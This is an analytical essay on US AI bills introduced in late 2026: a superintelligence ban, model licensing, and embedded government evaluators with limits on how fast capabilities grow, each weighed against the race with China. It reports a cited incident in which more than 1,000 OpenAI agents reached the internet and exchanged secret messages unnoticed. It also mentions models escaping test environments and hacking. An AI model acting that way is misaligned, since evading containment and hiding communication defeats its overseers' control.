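Lori Trahan (2026) goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, arguing that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls support her claim about voters better than the election does. But members of Congress respond to what they believe an election meant. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from the latest frontier AI bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

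## Bills to ban, license or pace advanced AI

In the last four months of 2026, members of Congress proposed bills that would do more than require reports and audits. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligent AI outright. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require government approval for each advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Unlike a reporting rule, a ban or a long pause could eliminate the United States' entire lead over China.

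### What the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition might include a very capable office assistant that poses no threat. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill the sponsors unveiled on September 23 covers systems that exceed human ability, a slightly narrower definition.

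The bill (S. 5493) also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to the text quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally.

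Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After the pause, an advanced system would need federal approval before deployment. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means the government dissolves them. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

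Sanders and Casar's main evidence is the Hugging Face attack. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar also argue that the bill only holds companies to promises they have already made. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards. But those promises left each company to judge its own systems, while the bill would pause all of them, including any with adequate safeguards.

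### Whether it would criminalize today's AI

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already sell, and the sponsors' words support this. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. It covers systems that can automate this research as well as those that can "greatly" accelerate it, so a court would not have to decide how much acceleration is enough.

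Sanders and Casar might answer that this is the point of the bill, since they think current models are already out of control. The department could also let a company keep a model once it had removed the dangerous capabilities. Removing them may be feasible for some kinds of hacking, but it is much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments. A model that could not do AI research would probably be bad at most other technical work too.

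The public case for the bill puts more weight on the pause than on this part. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote on the day of the announcement that he did not object to Sanders's post on X, which asked for a global pause, but that the proposal itself went too far (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

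Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are reckless when they know about a serious risk and ignore it. Developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have trained it, so an engineer who suspected that a training run might produce a forbidden trait could commit a crime by finishing it. Supporters can reply that the engineer should stop, but the same suspicion would apply to nearly every large training run today.

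More broadly, Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. The law already does this for some very dangerous things, such as certain pathogens, which are illegal to possess without registering even if they are never released. The comparison works well for a system that could overthrow a government, but it works for one that helps programmers train better models only if one accepts that such help would quickly lead to the more dangerous system.

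The possession ban could also hurt safety research. Researchers studying why models break out of their test environments need models that do this. The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for such research. Unless the law or the new department allowed it, the pause would stop some of the safety research it was meant to give more time to.

### A ban that starts in one country

Neither the summary nor the September 3 announcement names China, but both address other countries. US policy would be to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world." Sanders wants the ban to apply "at home and around the world."

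The domestic ban would take effect even if the diplomacy had not succeeded, which is what Marcus means by "unilateral." The sponsors could better answer the race argument by saying that a superintelligence nobody can control is worth nothing to the country that builds it first. Casar said that building one could risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans," which would be true whether an American or a Chinese company built it. This contradicts the premise that losing the lead is worse than the risk.

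But the reply covers only superintelligence. The bill would also stop work on systems that people can control and want, including cyber defenses and models that speed up research. If China kept building those, it would gain a real advantage, and the sponsors' only answers to this are diplomacy and export controls.

The pause makes the problem worse because it could easily last longer than the estimated American lead of about eight months. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau didn't issue its most important mortgage rule until January 2013. A Department of Artificial Intelligence might move faster in an emergency, but it would be writing rules on a subject that even experts understand poorly. The summary gives no deadline. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by approving weak rules, which would preserve the American lead but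 provide little safety.

The prohibition on possession would also apply to foreign models once they reached the United States. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model that could automate AI research, an American startup that downloaded it would break the law. This partly answers the objection that users would switch to Chinese models, though the government would struggle to find out who had a copy. The ban also would not limit the Chinese military's use of the same model.

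The summary also mentions no exemption for the American military or the intelligence agencies. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so the law would have to name government agencies clearly to bind them. Otherwise, the Pentagon could try to build the systems that OpenAI was banned from building. Some supporters of the race argument might find that reassuring, but it would undermine the case for a worldwide ban, because China would have no reason to exempt the Pentagon, a rival to its own companies.

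### Conditions on what other countries do

A law can make restraint depend on what rivals do. In 1992 Congress limited American nuclear tests and banned them after September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. A similar clause in an AI bill could lift a pause if a Chinese developer passed a certain level of capability. Monitoring would be harder than for nuclear tests, because nothing detects training runs the way seismometers detect most underground explosions. Evaluators can test any public Chinese model, but a secret one could pass that level without triggering the clause.

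A clause like this would fit what some AI executives have said. In March 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing. It also quoted Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders used these remarks to show that even the industry wants to slow down, but he did not attach their condition that others do the same.

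The bill he announced that month did put a condition on other countries. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect humanity from AI's dangers. China could claim that its security assessments qualify, but American officials would probably reply that those rules mainly protect the Communist Party. The United States has no such law itself, so the bill would also halt construction of new data centers at home until Congress passed an AI safety law.

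### Licensing under the MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as part of a package he presented as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. As in the FRONTIER Act, private verification organizations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

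Hashim and colleagues write that the bill in effect formalizes what the Trump administration already does. That may be the best reply to the claim that licensing would help China win. In 2026 the administration reviewed frontier models before release and used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. If officials already hold models back, a licensing law would mostly change the procedure, and companies might prefer a published standard to unexpected restrictions. But the existing review is voluntary, so this reply holds only to the extent that companies feel unable to refuse it.

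Schiff's own argument is more about self-regulation than China. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) says that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and failed. Schiff considered independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, and wanted a law requiring every company to have them. He listed national security among the things AI is disrupting, so he sees it as a reason to act.

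How long licensing delays a model depends on the staff who test it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a different plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the strength of such a rule depends on the agency's staff. Under a licensing rule, if a staff shortage causes evaluators to fall behind, the model stays off the market and the delay shortens the American lead. Congress can set a deadline for licensing decisions, but it must then choose whether a late decision counts as approval or denial.

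The institute also doubts that private assessors are the right choice. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. Private firms can pay higher salaries, though, and Congress can't easily cut their funding. Schiff's approach makes more sense if the number of frontier developers is going to grow.

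### Whether a license protects the largest companies

A license can keep out competitors, because large companies can more easily afford to apply and have the lawyers to influence the standards. When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics immediately said that OpenAI wanted to keep others out. JD Vance made the same general point in Paris. Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation," but Vance would be suspicious of their support.

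The objection is fairly weak for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because a startup that can afford to train one can afford the tests. It would become stronger if training got cheaper and the license threshold stayed the same, because a university or small company might then need approval for an ordinary model. The objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, which bans certain traits, because even a small model that is good at hacking could have a banned trait.

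Requiring approval can also distort competition among the large companies. If the regulator approves one company's model in March and its rival's in June, the first company has three months to win customers before the rival's model is released. Officials could give a company this advantage unintentionally, and a president with a grudge could do it deliberately. A right to a quick decision and a quick appeal would reduce this problem more than an exemption for small companies would.

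### Prior approval and free speech

The dispute over encryption code showed that a rule forbidding publication without official permission may be a prior restraint. The MONITOR Act's license is therefore easier to challenge than an audit, especially when it applies to an open-weight model. Screening for dangers rather than opinions would help the government's defense, but a court would also consider how narrow the grounds for refusal were.

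The sponsors of the ban compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and there is a precedent for restricting information about those weapons. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because he thought the danger of nuclear war justified the restraint. The government dropped the case that year after others published similar information, so no higher court reviewed his decision.

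The case is encouraging for a regulator who wants to block a model's release because it explains how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but much less useful for one whose concern is that the model is good at AI research. It also shows that publication by someone else can undermine a restraint. If a Chinese laboratory released weights with the same dangerous ability, an American developer could argue that refusing it a license no longer protected anyone.

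The Sanders–Casar bill would face a further objection because it forbids possession. People have some right to receive information, and a ban on downloading a model's weights interferes with that right. Rules on training are easier to defend because they apply before anyone has published anything.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Beyer (D-Virginia), Jacobs (D-California) and Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main frontier AI bills. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before the companies use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

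These provisions match most of what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for in September, including evaluations before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act also lets states do more. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

Nuclear power plants already work somewhat like this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each plant, where they can see things that a report would leave out. It moves them every few years so they don't become too friendly with the staff. Evaluators at AI companies would need a similar rotation rule, and a stricter rule about taking jobs at the companies they evaluate, where they could probably earn several times their government salary.

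Embedding evaluators with developers has two advantages for anyone worried about China. The model weights can stay on the developer's computers, which avoids the extra copies that the Foundation for American Innovation feared Marsha Blackburn's draft would create. The evaluators can also start while the model is still training, so the final review can be short. But tests before internal use could delay the next model, so they would have to be short too.

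The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under a rule like this, Hugging Face could seek damages from OpenAI. Liability is fairly compatible with the argument that regulation would slow the US in its race with China, because developers need no permission in advance and pay only if something goes wrong. But it does little to prevent the worst disasters. If AI agents did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, the developer would go bankrupt long before covering the full amount, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it careful enough about damage that large.

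The sponsors did not mention China when they released the outline. Jacobs argued against self-regulation, saying that "no industry gets to police itself." Maloy said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Beyer called the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world." He had led the House appeal in September, and Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) connects that appeal to cyberattacks and national security. Like Schiff, he treats national security as a reason to regulate.

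### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act deals with pacing. CAISI could make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models improve, or on the resources they put into developing them. It could also make them keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

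Limits on inputs are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because a regulator can count chips before training starts. But they don't restrict gains from more efficient training. If a company may double the computing power it uses for each new model, and it also makes its training methods twice as efficient, the new model gets the benefit of four times as much computing power without the company breaking any rule. Limits on capabilities would cover those gains, but nobody knows how capable a model is until it exists. A company that exceeded the limit would have to shelve or weaken a model it had already paid for, so it would be tempted to test the model badly.

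A limit on inputs might reduce the US lead less than it seems. Matt Sheehan estimates that China has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. If American computing power doubled every year under a limit and China's quadrupled, China would still need more than three years to catch up. Its models would catch up in quality sooner if it kept copying American methods.

The pacing clause answers the China objection by letting CAISI choose the limits instead of fixing them in advance. CAISI could keep them loose while a Chinese company was close behind, and tighten them if the US lead grew or the two governments reached an agreement. But CAISI may never use this power, because it is part of the Commerce Department and Trump has said he does not want to slow down.

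In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might even get Republican support. A few days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill, which, according to Reason, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

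Using AI to build AI is hard to define in law. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code is doing it, and nobody wants to jail engineers for that. The SAFE AI Act's test of meaningful human oversight is more workable because a regulator can revise it as practices change, but someone would still have to measure how much of the work people do. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators ask companies to estimate how much work AI completes without human review. Because it would set no limits, it would not reduce the US lead over China, and it would provide data that a later law on pacing would need.

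### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. An American company that finishes a model every six months would release three in that time. CAISI would need the delay to hire evaluators and write standards, but Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet covered the next 6 to 12 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. Those orders would be useful after an incident or an alarming test, but without evaluators in place, the secretary might not learn of the danger in time.

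The delay also weakens the China objection a little, because it would give companies a year and a half to prepare and the US and Chinese governments the same time to negotiate. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead stop development first and build the regulator afterward. A compromise could bring in evaluators early and set the standards later, since evaluators can observe a training run before there is agreement on what counts as a pass.

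| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No superintelligence and no systems with precursor traits; a pause on advanced AI | Approval before release | Government safety standards for frontier models |
| Who checks | A new Cabinet department | Private verification organizations, under a Commerce Department regulator | Government evaluators inside companies |
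| Effect on development | Stops it until rules exist | Holds back releases | Lets CAISI limit growth in capabilities or inputs |
| Best reply to the China objection | Nobody wins by building a system that nobody controls | Officials already hold models back informally | Regulators can adjust the limits |
| Main weakness of that reply | It does not cover useful systems that people can control | The current review is voluntary | Regulators may relax the limits when the race is close |
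| Free speech risk | High for the ban on possessing a model | High for open-weight models | Lower for testing, higher for blocked releases |
| State laws | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills can pass in its present form before January, when the current Congress ends and any bills already introduced expire. Sanders and Schiff will then have to reintroduce theirs, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Any later versions will need Republican votes in the Senate.

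The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. The ban has some bipartisan support outside Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, and Sanders has appeared alongside Steve Bannon at an AI conference. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the two men already both opposed data centers. Bannon's audience may be easier to persuade than Republican senators, who have so far been much more willing to restrict Nvidia's sales to China than OpenAI's work in the US.
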